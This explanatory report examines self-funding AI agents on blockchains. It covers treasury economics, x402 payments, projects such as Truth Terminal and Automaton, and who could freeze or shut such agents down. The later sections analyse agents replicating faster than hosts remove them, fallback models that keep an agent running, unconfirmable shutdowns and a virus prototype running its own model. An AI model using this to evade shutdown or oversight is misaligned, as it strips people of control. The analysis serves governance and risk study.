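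The court can order all five members of the signature group to pause the contract, but only three need to comply. The pause can still go ahead if two refuse, lose their keys or live in a country that ignores the order. If three refuse, the payments continue. Even a successful pause would not return money to the fraud's victims unless the contract included a way to move the funds. The group protects the agent's users but also puts them at risk, since three dishonest signers could freeze a legitimate treasury.

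Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum, has used both a small committee and a token vote, which differ in speed. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, moved 8,426 of the stolen ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's voting token, to a holding address.

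Only a token vote could release the money. Binance requested one on 5 November and estimated that the process would take about 49 days, according to *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) on the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞. The timetable allowed a week for discussion, a week for an informal vote, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days of waiting before the transfer. The binding vote also needed a quorum of 150 million ARB, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million in favour. A smaller DAO could set shorter periods, but a vote that closes in an hour would give most members no chance to take part.

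No single token-holder could stop the payments, even under a court order. A court could tell a large holder how to vote, but the others could outvote that person or fail to reach the quorum. Hu and Rong accept that signature groups and DAOs allow a collective human override, though they note that few members tend to vote and the wealthiest have the most votes.

The people who run such systems already take courts into account. Coin Insider reports that Binance's proposal forbids delivery of the money while a court order prevents it. Binance also promised to pay the legal costs of the Security Council's members, with no upper limit, which suggests that someone expected them to be sued. According to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026), Binance says that some exchanges and token issuers return frozen funds only under a formal court order.

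### When a chain overrides its own contracts

A deployed contract is permanent only as long as the validators keep running the same rules. If enough of them agree, they can ignore an address, change a balance or abandon recent blocks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) therefore overstates when it says that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, transactions cannot be halted or reversed, and contracts cannot be deleted or changed. An earlier passage of the paper makes an exception for anyone who gains control of most of a blockchain's computers.

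The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum that raised about 12.7 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Its contract sent a departing member's money before reducing that member's balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that asked for another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million to $60 million. The fund's rules locked the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

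Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners, who did the work that validators do today, refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money. They dropped the plan after researchers showed that attackers could exploit it to overload the miners. The developers then wrote new software that would move the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a refund contract, without anyone's signature. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of votes favoured the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. The change took effect on 20 July 2016.

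Supporters of reversing the theft wanted to repay the victims and keep the thief from owning a large part of a young currency. Opponents argued that the contract had done what its code allowed, and that a network which reversed one transaction could face demands to reverse others. Some opponents kept running the old software, and their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

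On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze most of the rest, about $162 million, by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with a little over one-third can block it.

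Freezing the money did not return it, so the validators voted on a software change that would let the funds move without the attacker's signature. Within a week of the theft, validators with about 91% of the voting power had approved it, and the money went to a wallet that several organisations controlled jointly on behalf of Cetus's users. Justin Bons, founder of the investment firm Cyber Capital, objected that the validators were colluding to censor transactions and that their ability to do so showed Sui was centralised. His objection applies equally to an agent's money. Sui had little more than a hundred validators, and a government that could influence a third of their voting power could have an address frozen.

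Validators on Cronos, a blockchain backed by the company Crypto.com, discarded about 11,000 blocks after a $74 million attack on 30 August 2026, as Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*. This erased nearly two hours of the chain's history, including transactions unrelated to the attack.

In April 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council used a more precise method to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, from a $292 million theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, used a new function to move the stolen ether, and restored the original contract, all in one indivisible operation. This was a proxy upgrade on the scale of a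 whole network. An agent on Arbitrum could therefore keep its money in an immutable contract and still lose access to it, because the network beneath the contract can be upgraded.

### Why large chains rarely intervene

Ethereum has not repeated its 2016 reversal, even when doing so would have taken nothing from anyone else. In November 2017, a user took control of a logic contract shared by hundreds of wallets from the company Parity and deleted it, apparently by accident. This left more than 500,000 ether stuck in the wallets. In a poll the following April, about 55% of the ether-weighted votes opposed a rescue, and the developers did not carry one out.

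IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that after the much larger Binance theft, companies froze about $2.7 billion, mostly in stablecoins, while the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. No company issues ether or bitcoin, so none could freeze those coins.

A rescue is harder on a large chain. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, and although big operators run many of them, no small group can quickly make a change on its own. Exchanges, stablecoin issuers and application developers also have to adopt the same version, or the chain may split as it did in 2016. A rewind like the one on Cronos would undo other people's trades, including sales where the buyer had already received the goods. It would also require Ethereum's validators to abandon finalized blocks, and under the current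 rules, validators who vote for two conflicting histories lose part or all of their deposits.

The DAO was also unusually large, holding about 15% of all the ether in existence, so a large part of the community had money in it. The 420,000 ether from the Binance theft is less than 0.5% of today's supply, and few agents are likely to control anything close to that. A regulator could not realistically expect Ethereum to change its software because of one agent's treasury. A small chain with a few dozen cooperative validators, or a network with an emergency committee, could make such a change much more easily.

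Even a successful override would affect only what is on the chain. After a freeze, the agent's language model would still run on its server and could spend any money the agent held elsewhere.

### Fixed rules and a changeable model

An immutable treasury contract applies the same limits to every payment, even if the developer replaces the language model or a stranger plants a false memory. This can help a regulator. An inspector who reads an immutable contract that allows one ether a day to ten approved suppliers can rely on those limits a year later, whereas the deployer of an upgradeable proxy could remove them the morning after the inspection. In the court-order example, nobody could stop the immutable contract, but its daily limit also prevented the agent from emptying the treasury in a single transaction. Hu and Rong describe this kind of control as architectural constraint, which works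 whether or not the controlled system understands or accepts the rule.

The same permanence preserves bad rules. If one of the ten suppliers turned out to be a front for criminals, nobody could remove it from the list. Marino and Juels give a worse case, in which an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep attracting victims even after it was exposed as a fraud. They call for research into kill switches for smart contracts, which the law could also require.

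A builder can make a contract partly changeable, instead of fixing it permanently or letting an administrator rewrite it. The code could let a group of keyholders pause an agent's payments, lower its daily limit or remove a supplier, but not raise the limit or add a recipient. The keyholders could then obey a court order to stop the agent, but could not use their keys to steal from it.

Any such limit covers only the money inside the contract. If customers pay the agent at a separate address controlled by its own private key, the agent can spend that income freely. The contract can also check only a payment's amount and recipient, not what the payment is for, so an approved supplier could be providing stolen data instead of computing power.

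## Can an agent pay for its own existence?

A funder can normally end a software project by refusing to pay its bills. Hu and Rong argue that this lever no longer works on an agent that pays its own computing costs. Such an agent is self-sufficient, meaning that its income at least equals what it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on how such agents might develop, write the condition roughly like this:

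expected income ≥ model calls + outside tools + servers and storage + blockchain fees + failed attempts

Every term covers the same period, such as a week. The last term can be large, because model companies charge for a call even if the answer is useless.

### How long a treasury lasts

An agent that fails this test can still run for years on savings. As long as its costs exceed its income, the time it has left is:

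days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

Suppose an agent holds $50,000 in a dollar stablecoin, spends $40 a day and earns $15. It loses $25 a day, so the money lasts 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. With no income, it would last 1,250 days.

Suppose the $50,000 is in the agent's own token, and the token loses 90% of its value. The treasury is then worth $5,000 and lasts 200 days. It would probably run out sooner, because selling a thinly traded token pushes its price down further. A stablecoin avoids this risk, although its issuer can freeze it.

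A gift or a speculative token can therefore sustain an agent that earns too little to cover its costs. An agent that has run for two years may have been funded by paying customers or by one generous donor.

The $40 is an assumption, and real costs vary widely. Qu and colleagues cite a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker reports a cost of about one dollar an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day. They also note that frameworks such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, can cost far more because they send the model so much text. It is unclear whether decentralized hardware lowers the bill. Few studies have measured whether decentralization reduces costs, according to the University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO*, which announces a survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group.

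### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of income is donations, for which the agent only needs to attract attention. The second is a token. On Virtuals Protocol, the agent-building toolkit, a new agent's token starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. Once the token reaches a set value, trading moves to a public exchange. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that more than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025.

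A token's market value can be much larger than the agent's treasury. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, most of which other people own. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but according to Yu and colleagues its treasury never held more than $2,244. At $40 a day, that would have paid for eight weeks of operation.

An agent can also trade with the money it has. Yu and colleagues cite a four-month test in which most language-model agents did worse than buying and holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. The team behind the ElizaOS framework told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Newer models may do better, but *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) finds that companies release only partial results and that no industry-wide benchmark exists.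 If an agent's wallet is public, rivals can also watch its trades and buy ahead of it.

Even a successful trading agent may earn nothing for itself, because the profit belongs to the user when the agent trades from the user's wallet. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes platforms such as Griffain, whose agents make recurring purchases or sell at a target price from wallets the user controls.

The last source is paid work. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to cover the cheap model's $24 but not the example's $40. This is one person's account of one week, and Qu and colleagues give no figure for the agent's costs.

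### How x402 works

An agent that sells small services needs a way to collect small payments. Card fees are too high for this. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu et al., 2026) gives a standard American online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is about 30 times the price of a one-cent request. Banks also expect account holders to have a legal identity.

Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, according to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026). The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved decades ago and that websites hardly ever used. If an agent wants to buy a weather forecast for one cent, the exchange works like this:

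1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC to that address. This is only a signed message, so the agent needs no ether for a transaction fee.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, usually a company that works for the seller, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the fee.
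6. The USDC contract moves the money, and the server sends the forecast.

An agent can sell as well as buy, and neither side needs a bank account. But both depend on the facilitator. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* points out that the protocol does not force the facilitator to act correctly and gives the buyer no way to check. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that each payment request includes the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason in readable text. The seller and the facilitator therefore learn what an agent is buying, even if the agent runs in a TEE.

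Software errors can also cost a seller money. Jin and colleagues examined problems that developers had reported in agent projects. In one project, the server could check the buyer's authorisation and do the paid work without ever collecting the payment.

### How much money moves through x402

*Hardening x402* cites an estimate that x402 was handling $600 million a year in early 2026. Blockchain records show much less. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, over 280 days ending in June 2026. Solana, another large blockchain, added $9.0 million. At that rate, the two networks together handle about $69 million a year. The $600 million estimate is nearly nine times as large, though it may cover other networks or a busier period.

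Many of the payments did not come from customers. Because the facilitator pays the transaction fees, an operator can send money back and forth between its own wallets at almost no cost and make a service look popular. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000 in fees.

To find real customers, they grouped wallets that appeared to be connected, for instance because the same source had funded them. They then checked whether each payment left its group:

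- In 21% of payments, with 54% of the value, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. The researchers call these fictitious.
- Another 64% of payments stayed within a group that was not completely closed. Some of these may be ordinary bookkeeping by a company that manages wallets for many users.
- The remaining 15% went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

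Genuine demand on Base therefore lies between $187,861, the amount that could be traced to a named service, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proven fictitious. Even the lower figure does not separate payments by agents from payments by human customers' software.

The typical seller earned very little. Ling and colleagues found 811 separate recipients on Base through Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. Median earnings among the 624 were $3.96.

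Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 30 days ending in early August 2026. Buyers on Base paid $639,049 to 84,314 sellers, or about $7.60 each. The average payment was 5.5 cents. At that price, an agent with costs of $40 a day would need about 730 paid requests a day, and the average seller received fewer than five.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is the best-known example of an agent with money, most of which came from admirers and speculators. According to *From ICO hype to AI utility*, a summary of a report by the cryptocurrency company HTX, Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. At the example's running cost of $40 a day, that gift alone could have kept an agent running for more than three years.

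The agent's larger fortune came from GOAT, a memecoin it promoted to its Twitter followers. A memecoin is a token with no business behind it, so its price depends almost entirely on attention. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC headline from October 2025 that calls the agent a "crypto millionaire", but Yu and colleagues put its treasury at only $17,485 on 30 November 2025. The sources may have counted different wallets, since Yu and colleagues also say Truth Terminal did not publish addresses that would let them verify its trades.

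Even the lower figure would cover $40 a day until February 2027 with no income. Yu and colleagues found that the treasury had lost money on its investments by the end of February 2026, while holders of GOAT were $24.1 million ahead as a group. Truth Terminal enriched some of its followers without showing that it could support itself through earnings. It had money because people enjoyed its posts. Entertainers do earn income this way, but few agents could repeat it.

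### Spore.fun

Spore.fun's builders tried to make agents support themselves through token sales. Hu and Rong describe how each agent issues its own token, uses the proceeds to pay for its TEE, and creates offspring only if the token's market value passes a threshold. The offspring vary randomly in how often they post, how they phrase their prompts, and how much trading activity they look for.

This process selects for agents that are good at selling tokens. An agent that writes useless posts could still reproduce if speculators expected its token's price to rise, while one that provides a useful service might not if its token was unfashionable. Market value also doesn't reliably indicate whether an agent can pay its bills, as Axelrod's treasury showed.

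Spore.fun demonstrated the mechanism in 2024, but Hu and Rong's description doesn't include income, costs or the number of surviving agents. Qu and colleagues consider Spore.fun only partly self-sovereign. They say most such systems rely on issuing memecoins and could fail if a platform changed its policies.

### Automaton

In February 2026, Conway Research attracted attention with Automaton, free software for agents that must earn enough to cover their own costs. *Automaton*, the project's introduction, calls it "the first AI that can earn its own existence". When a person starts an automaton, the software creates an Ethereum wallet and asks for a name and a first instruction. The agent then looks for work and buys its own computing.

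The software adjusts the agent's spending to its balance. When the agent has plenty of money, it uses an expensive model. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper one and drops less important tasks. If the balance keeps falling, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. This can keep an agent running much longer. If the agent with $5,000 left could halve its costs to $20 a day and still earn $15 a day, the money would last 1,000 days instead of 200, though the agent might earn less with a cheaper model.

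A successful automaton can create another by renting a new virtual machine, putting money in the new agent's wallet and writing its first instruction. Conway Research gives every automaton three fixed laws, which forbid it from causing harm and require it to stop running if it cannot earn money honestly.

The agents depend heavily on the company that designed them. They run on Conway Cloud, where they pay in stablecoins to rent servers and use models such as Claude and GPT, without a human account. The project's creator wrote that he had bought more physical servers to make room for them. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, describes Automaton as an open-source body with a closed-source vital system. Anyone can copy the agent's code, but Conway Research controls the servers and decides whether to keep selling access. Conway itself depends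 on Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide whether to keep supplying it.

The agent's creator can also use the software's commands to read its logs and add money to its account, so an automaton that stays in operation may be running on its own earnings or on its creator's money. Conway Research's introduction gives no earnings for any agent. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, says that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could work at a meaningful scale.

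Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project's direction. According to Bankless, he argued that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI and that agents like these lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. The longer an agent runs before a person checks its work, the more harm an early mistake can do. Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied that cryptocurrency has always advanced through strange experiments. Bankless partly agreed with both and suggested testing such agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could do little damage.

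Buterin's objection applies whether or not Automaton makes money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to earn a steady income may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Conway Research's laws forbid this, but they restrain an agent only if its model follows them.

### Registered agents and working agents

Counts of registered agents can make this economy look much larger than it is. Automaton registers each agent under ERC-8004, a standard introduced on Ethereum in January 2026. Registration creates a blockchain entry that can point to a file describing the agent and its services. Anyone can create an entry, and an entry does not prove that the agent exists.

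*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 173,473 registrations on three networks. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no file address, and nearly half were created in batches.

| Evidence | Count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identities on 26 networks, August 2026 | 386,665 | Whether a working program exists |
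| Identities with a valid file and a listed service, three networks, May 2026 | About 12,000 of 173,473 | Whether the service has customers |
| Sampled agent wallets that sent a transaction, January to August 2026 | 445 of 605 | Whether a program or a person acted, and whether the wallet made money |
| Recipients in Coinbase's x402 catalogue that had earned $10 or more, June 2026 | 249 of 811 | Whether the seller is an agent, and what it costs to run |

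The first and third rows come from Jin and colleagues. The counts cover different networks and dates, so they do not follow one group of agents from registration to income. None of the counts identifies an agent whose earnings cover its costs. To show that it covers its costs, an agent would have to publish its bills and income and prove that the income came from outsiders.

Customers also have trouble finding a good agent. ERC-8004 lets them leave ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found signs that most reviewers on each network were fake identities working together. On Base, removing the suspicious ratings left 87% of rated agents with no ratings. The median cost of posting a rating there was less than a third of a cent. If buyers cannot tell honest agents from dishonest ones, an honest agent could struggle to charge more.

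### The study of 1,900 projects

Yu and colleagues did the broadest study of agents that claim to invest. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and the third is affiliated with IC3 and the company Ava Labs. Their paper is separate from IC3's survey of cryptocurrency and AI.

The researchers started with about 1,900 AI-themed projects from CoinGecko and added 182 companies from a database of venture funding. They found 1,035 that offered investment or trading agents, and chose ten for closer study because they were large or represented different strategies. The ten are therefore not a random sample. The researchers also interviewed developers of ElizaOS and Virtuals.

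Only three of the ten traded with pooled money. Two put funds into passive strategies, such as lending, and the other five gave advice or ran simulations. Even where an agent's wallet was public, the researchers could not tell whether a program or a person had approved its trades. The projects had not shown that their agents were autonomous, though the researchers did not show that people were secretly in charge. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services.

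The well-known figure of $191.7 million in losses comes from a smaller part of the study, which covers 925,323 wallets that held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana, measured at the end of February 2026. The study tracked each wallet's balance from day to day, treating an increase as a purchase at that day's price and a decrease as a sale of the oldest tokens first. Someone who bought 100 tokens at $1, sold 40 at $3 and kept 60 that fell to 10 cents would have gained $80 on the sale and lost $54 on the rest, for a profit of $26.

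This method can record losses that nobody suffered, because the data do not distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer between a person's own wallets. If a founder received free tokens when the price was $2 and the price later fell to 10 cents, the method would count a loss of $1.90 per token.

The total also depends heavily on one project, Aiccelerate DAO, where 9,982 wallets lost an average of $16,614, or about $166 million altogether. One wallet accounted for $56.7 million of that. If it belonged to an insider who had received the tokens for free, the true loss would be much smaller.

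A more reliable finding is that more wallets lost money than made it on each of the 11 projects. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains. The tokens fell an average of 93% from their highest prices, close to the 90% fall in the treasury example.

Some agents held their own tokens, as the example assumed. The treasury of ai16z, the agent that made ElizaOS famous, included ai16z tokens and was worth almost $23 million at its peak. Yu and colleagues put it at $138,957 on 30 November 2025. Withdrawals may explain part of the fall. The remainder would still cover expenses of $40 a day for more than nine years, so a very large speculative boom can fund a cheap agent long after the boom ends.

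### What stands in the way

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sufficient agents are a near-term possibility, but they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They describe four obstacles.

Agents have struggled to complete whole jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, Manus, a leading agent, finished only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Models have improved since then, so the number is probably out of date. But success at short tasks is still a poor guide to income, because a client who orders an architectural design will not pay for half of it.

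Researchers also rarely measure whether agents make a profit. Benchmarks usually record whether an agent finished a task, but not how much it spent. An agent that spends $12 on model calls to write a report and sells it for $10 would pass such a benchmark despite losing $2.

The third obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step job without a mistake only about 13% of the time. Good agents catch some of their mistakes, but each correction costs money.

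Finally, an agent has to adapt when prices change or a website blocks it. It can rewrite its own instructions or code, but a change that solves one problem may break something that used to work. An ordinary company has staff who can notice this and restore the old version.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent does not need to be good at everything. It could make a profit in one narrow field, or only some of the time, and live on savings in between. The treasury arithmetic supports this, and falling model prices help the agent, but they also help its competitors. If anyone can download the same model and offer the same service, customers can push the price down towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the agent little to save.

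### Copying to other machines

An agent that can pay its bills still depends on its host, which can switch off the machine. Qu and colleagues therefore treat copying as the next stage after self-sufficiency. A family of agents persists if it creates working copies faster than others shut them down.

An unprofitable agent runs out of money sooner if it copies itself. If the agent with $50,000 and a daily loss of $25 creates one copy with the same costs and income, the two together lose $50 a day, and the money lasts 1,000 days instead of 2,000. Only an agent that earns more than it spends can keep adding copies without new donations.

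The copies may also keep a financial link to their developer. Qu and colleagues expect early systems to use a shared wallet, or to send the developer part of each copy's surplus, because developers want to be paid. Fully independent copies would be harder to interfere with, but the developer would earn nothing from them.

Programs can already pay for their own copies. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, which rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and starts new instances on them. EternalSeedBox has to spend real money on each copy, whereas programs in Tierra, an earlier experiment, copied themselves inside a simulated environment and competed only for memory and processor time.

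*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, requiring an agent to copy its model as well as its code to another machine without human supervision. An automaton that calls Claude through Conway Cloud does not meet this definition, because its offspring depend on the same outside model. An agent with an open-weight model could meet it, but would have to pay for hardware powerful enough to run the model.

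An agent could avoid paying for computing power by stealing it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. Such a program would need no income, though it would lose each machine whose owner noticed the infection and disconnected it.

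## Who could still switch one off?

An agent with plenty of money still needs other people's machines and services. A cloud company can delete a virtual machine, a social platform can suspend an account, and a regulator can order either of them to do so. But Hu and Rong argue in *Sovereign Agents* that some agents have no off switch that any one party could use. On decentralized infrastructure, they claim, there may be nobody able to carry out a regulator's order, even if everyone involved is willing to obey it.

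### Six layers

Hu and Rong divide the technology beneath a DeAgent into six layers. They argue that the operators at each layer have good reasons for not taking responsibility for what happens in the layers above. The table lists these reasons alongside the powers that people at each layer still have.

| Layer | Why nobody there answers for the agent, according to Hu and Rong | What somebody can still do |
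|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Cable owners carry data whatever its content, and the network has spare routes | A data centre can unplug one machine |
| Internet protocols | Providers pass on packets that they cannot read | A provider can disconnect one customer |
| Blockchain | Validators run every valid transaction, whatever its purpose | Enough validators acting together can freeze an address |
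| DePIN | Hosts cannot see what they are running | A host can shut down a program it cannot read |
| TEE | Neither the host nor the manufacturer can look inside | The host can cut the power, and the manufacturer can stop certifying the machine |
| Agent | It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it | Anyone with the right to update it can replace its code |

Most of the reasons in the middle column depend on the host being unable to inspect the agent. A host who cannot read an agent's memory cannot obey an order to stop every agent that commits fraud, because the host does not know which ones do. Hu and Rong correctly write that operators cannot comply with "content-based orders", but operators can still easily obey an order to switch off a particular machine.

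A regulator would first have to find the machine running the agent. An attestation quote identifies the program but doesn't show where it is running. But an agent that pays its own bills on a public blockchain leaves a record of payments to its suppliers. If it sends the same address $40 every day, an investigator can guess that the address belongs to a host and ask a marketplace or an exchange who owns it. This may not work if the agent pays through a privacy service or the host has never given anyone a name.

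Ethereum validators have generally been free to leave a transaction out of their blocks and lose only the fee, although Hu and Rong say that a validator who refuses a transaction breaks the protocol's rules and pays a penalty. Another validator usually includes the transaction soon afterwards, so one refusal delays a payment without stopping it.

### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use six properties to judge how far these layers resist intervention. Five are the number and spread of the machines that run the program, the agent's sole control of its keys, shared control over settings, resources to outlast the loss of a provider, and code that nobody can change. The sixth is path dependency, the degree to which earlier choices limit later changes. For example, a builder who puts an agent's money in an immutable contract cannot add a pause function later.

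Hu and Rong give no units or weights for these properties, so their ranking of Spore.fun as "near-maximally sovereign" is a qualitative judgement.

An agent can use a network that has all six properties without gaining them itself. Ethereum's many validators secure only the agent's money, while its program may run on a single server. Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from each layer, but a DePIN with a thousand hosts protects an agent only if the agent has copies on several of them or can start a new copy in time.

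The six layers also leave out important suppliers such as stablecoin issuers, exchanges, social platforms and domain registrars. They include the model as part of the agent, although most agents rent theirs. Hu and Rong partly acknowledge these omissions when they place Truth Terminal's weakness, its Twitter account, at the "application layer", which is not one of the six. Their later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, uses a different list that counts the model separately.

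### The model provider and the host

Hu and colleagues note that an agent halts at once if a model company bans its account or retires the model it uses. Its money is safe and its server still runs, but the harness receives no more decisions to carry out. A game developer they interviewed thought most of today's agents would collapse without their data feeds or model access. Two other interviewees also saw this as a way to deactivate an agent.

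The halt may be temporary, because other models are available. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. But an agent without a model cannot work out that it needs a new one, so the ordinary code around the model must already include a fallback. Otherwise a person has to step in. Running an open-weight model avoids the problem but requires more powerful hardware, which fewer hosts offer.

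A host can shut down an agent by switching off the machine it runs on, however much money the agent has. In Qu and colleagues' four-level scheme, a level 1 agent depends on a sponsor for its money and accounts. A level 2 agent pays its own costs but runs in one place, which leaves it vulnerable to a shutdown by its host. Level 3 agents can restart themselves on other machines, and level 4 agents can also rewrite their own methods when platforms change their rules.

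A group of copies survives only while new ones start working faster than hosts or authorities remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If, on average, each copy takes 20 days to pay for and start another, and hosts remove each copy after 10 days, the group shrinks by half about every two weeks. If hosts take 40 days to remove a copy instead, the group doubles about every four weeks.

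Even a group that meets the condition can die out through bad luck. If launches and removals occur independently at the second pair of rates, a group that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of eventually dying out, and a group that starts with ten has about a 0.1% chance. In practice, removals may not be independent, because copies that share a wallet, a marketplace or a software flaw could all fail on the same day.

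Authorities would also struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. A developer at a decentralized cloud company told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. A host can show that its own machine is off, but it can't show that nobody has a backup of the agent.

### Keys, marketplaces and blockchain access

If a key management service shuts down, a running agent can continue to spend because its keys are already inside the TEE. But it has to request the keys again when its machine restarts or it moves to another. If no copy of the keys exists elsewhere, the money then stays at its address for ever. Whoever maintains the list of approved programs can cut off a single agent in the same way by removing its entry. A chip manufacturer could do something similar by withdrawing a machine's certification, because the service would then reject that machine's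 quotes.

Several operators can run a key service jointly, so that losing one operator does no harm. But an agent that loses its keys cannot recover them from an unrelated service, because that service never had them.

If a DePIN marketplace turned an agent away, the agent could not rent another machine there, though one it had already rented might run until the rental ended. It could try another marketplace or a commercial cloud that accepts cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong point out that an agent in a commercial cloud can move to a DePIN when a government applies pressure, but they don't say who would move it. If the developer has to do it, the regulator can still give orders to the developer.

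An agent usually checks its balance and sends payments through a blockchain access provider, a company such as Infura or Alchemy that runs computers connected to the network. Without a connection to the network, the agent cannot check or spend its money. The provider is probably the easiest supplier to replace, because many companies offer the same service, anyone with a suitable computer can connect directly, and the provider has no power over the money itself.

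### How a stablecoin issuer freezes an address

Stablecoin issuers can do much more. Tether, a company based in El Salvador, issues USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin. It freezes an address on Ethereum roughly like this:

1. Tether chooses the address, often because police have asked it to or because the address is on a sanctions list.
2. The people who hold the USDT contract's administrator keys sign a transaction that adds the address to a blacklist inside the contract.
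3. A validator includes the transaction in a block.
4. Whenever the address tries to send USDT, the contract checks the blacklist and rejects the transfer.

An agent at that address would still have its private key, and could still spend any ether there and receive more USDT. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner. Circle's USDC contract blocks payments in both directions, so an agent at a frozen address could not collect its USDC earnings.

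Tether can freeze several addresses at once. On 9 November 2026, it froze five Ethereum addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). All five entries appeared in the same block.

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, as The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports. More than 1.5 billion of that came from the October theft at Binance, which Tether says it dealt with within 30 minutes. Tether has returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by reissuing tokens. In April 2026, acting on information from US authorities, it froze $344 million at two addresses one day before the US Treasury publicly linked them to Iran's central bank.

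채 (2026), in *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*, gives the same total, from Tether's chief executive. Outsiders can check individual freezes on the blockchain, but the total is Tether's own figure. The article also describes a new joint effort by Tether, the blockchain Tron and the analysis company Chainalysis to block criminal USDT before anyone reports it. The targets in these reports are thieves, fraudsters and organisations under sanctions. The reports don't describe any of them as AI agents, but the contract applies the blacklist in the same way whether a person or a program holds the key.

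A freeze can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion after the Binance theft, and *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to hackers. An agent that sells services to strangers could have its money frozen because one customer paid with stolen tokens.

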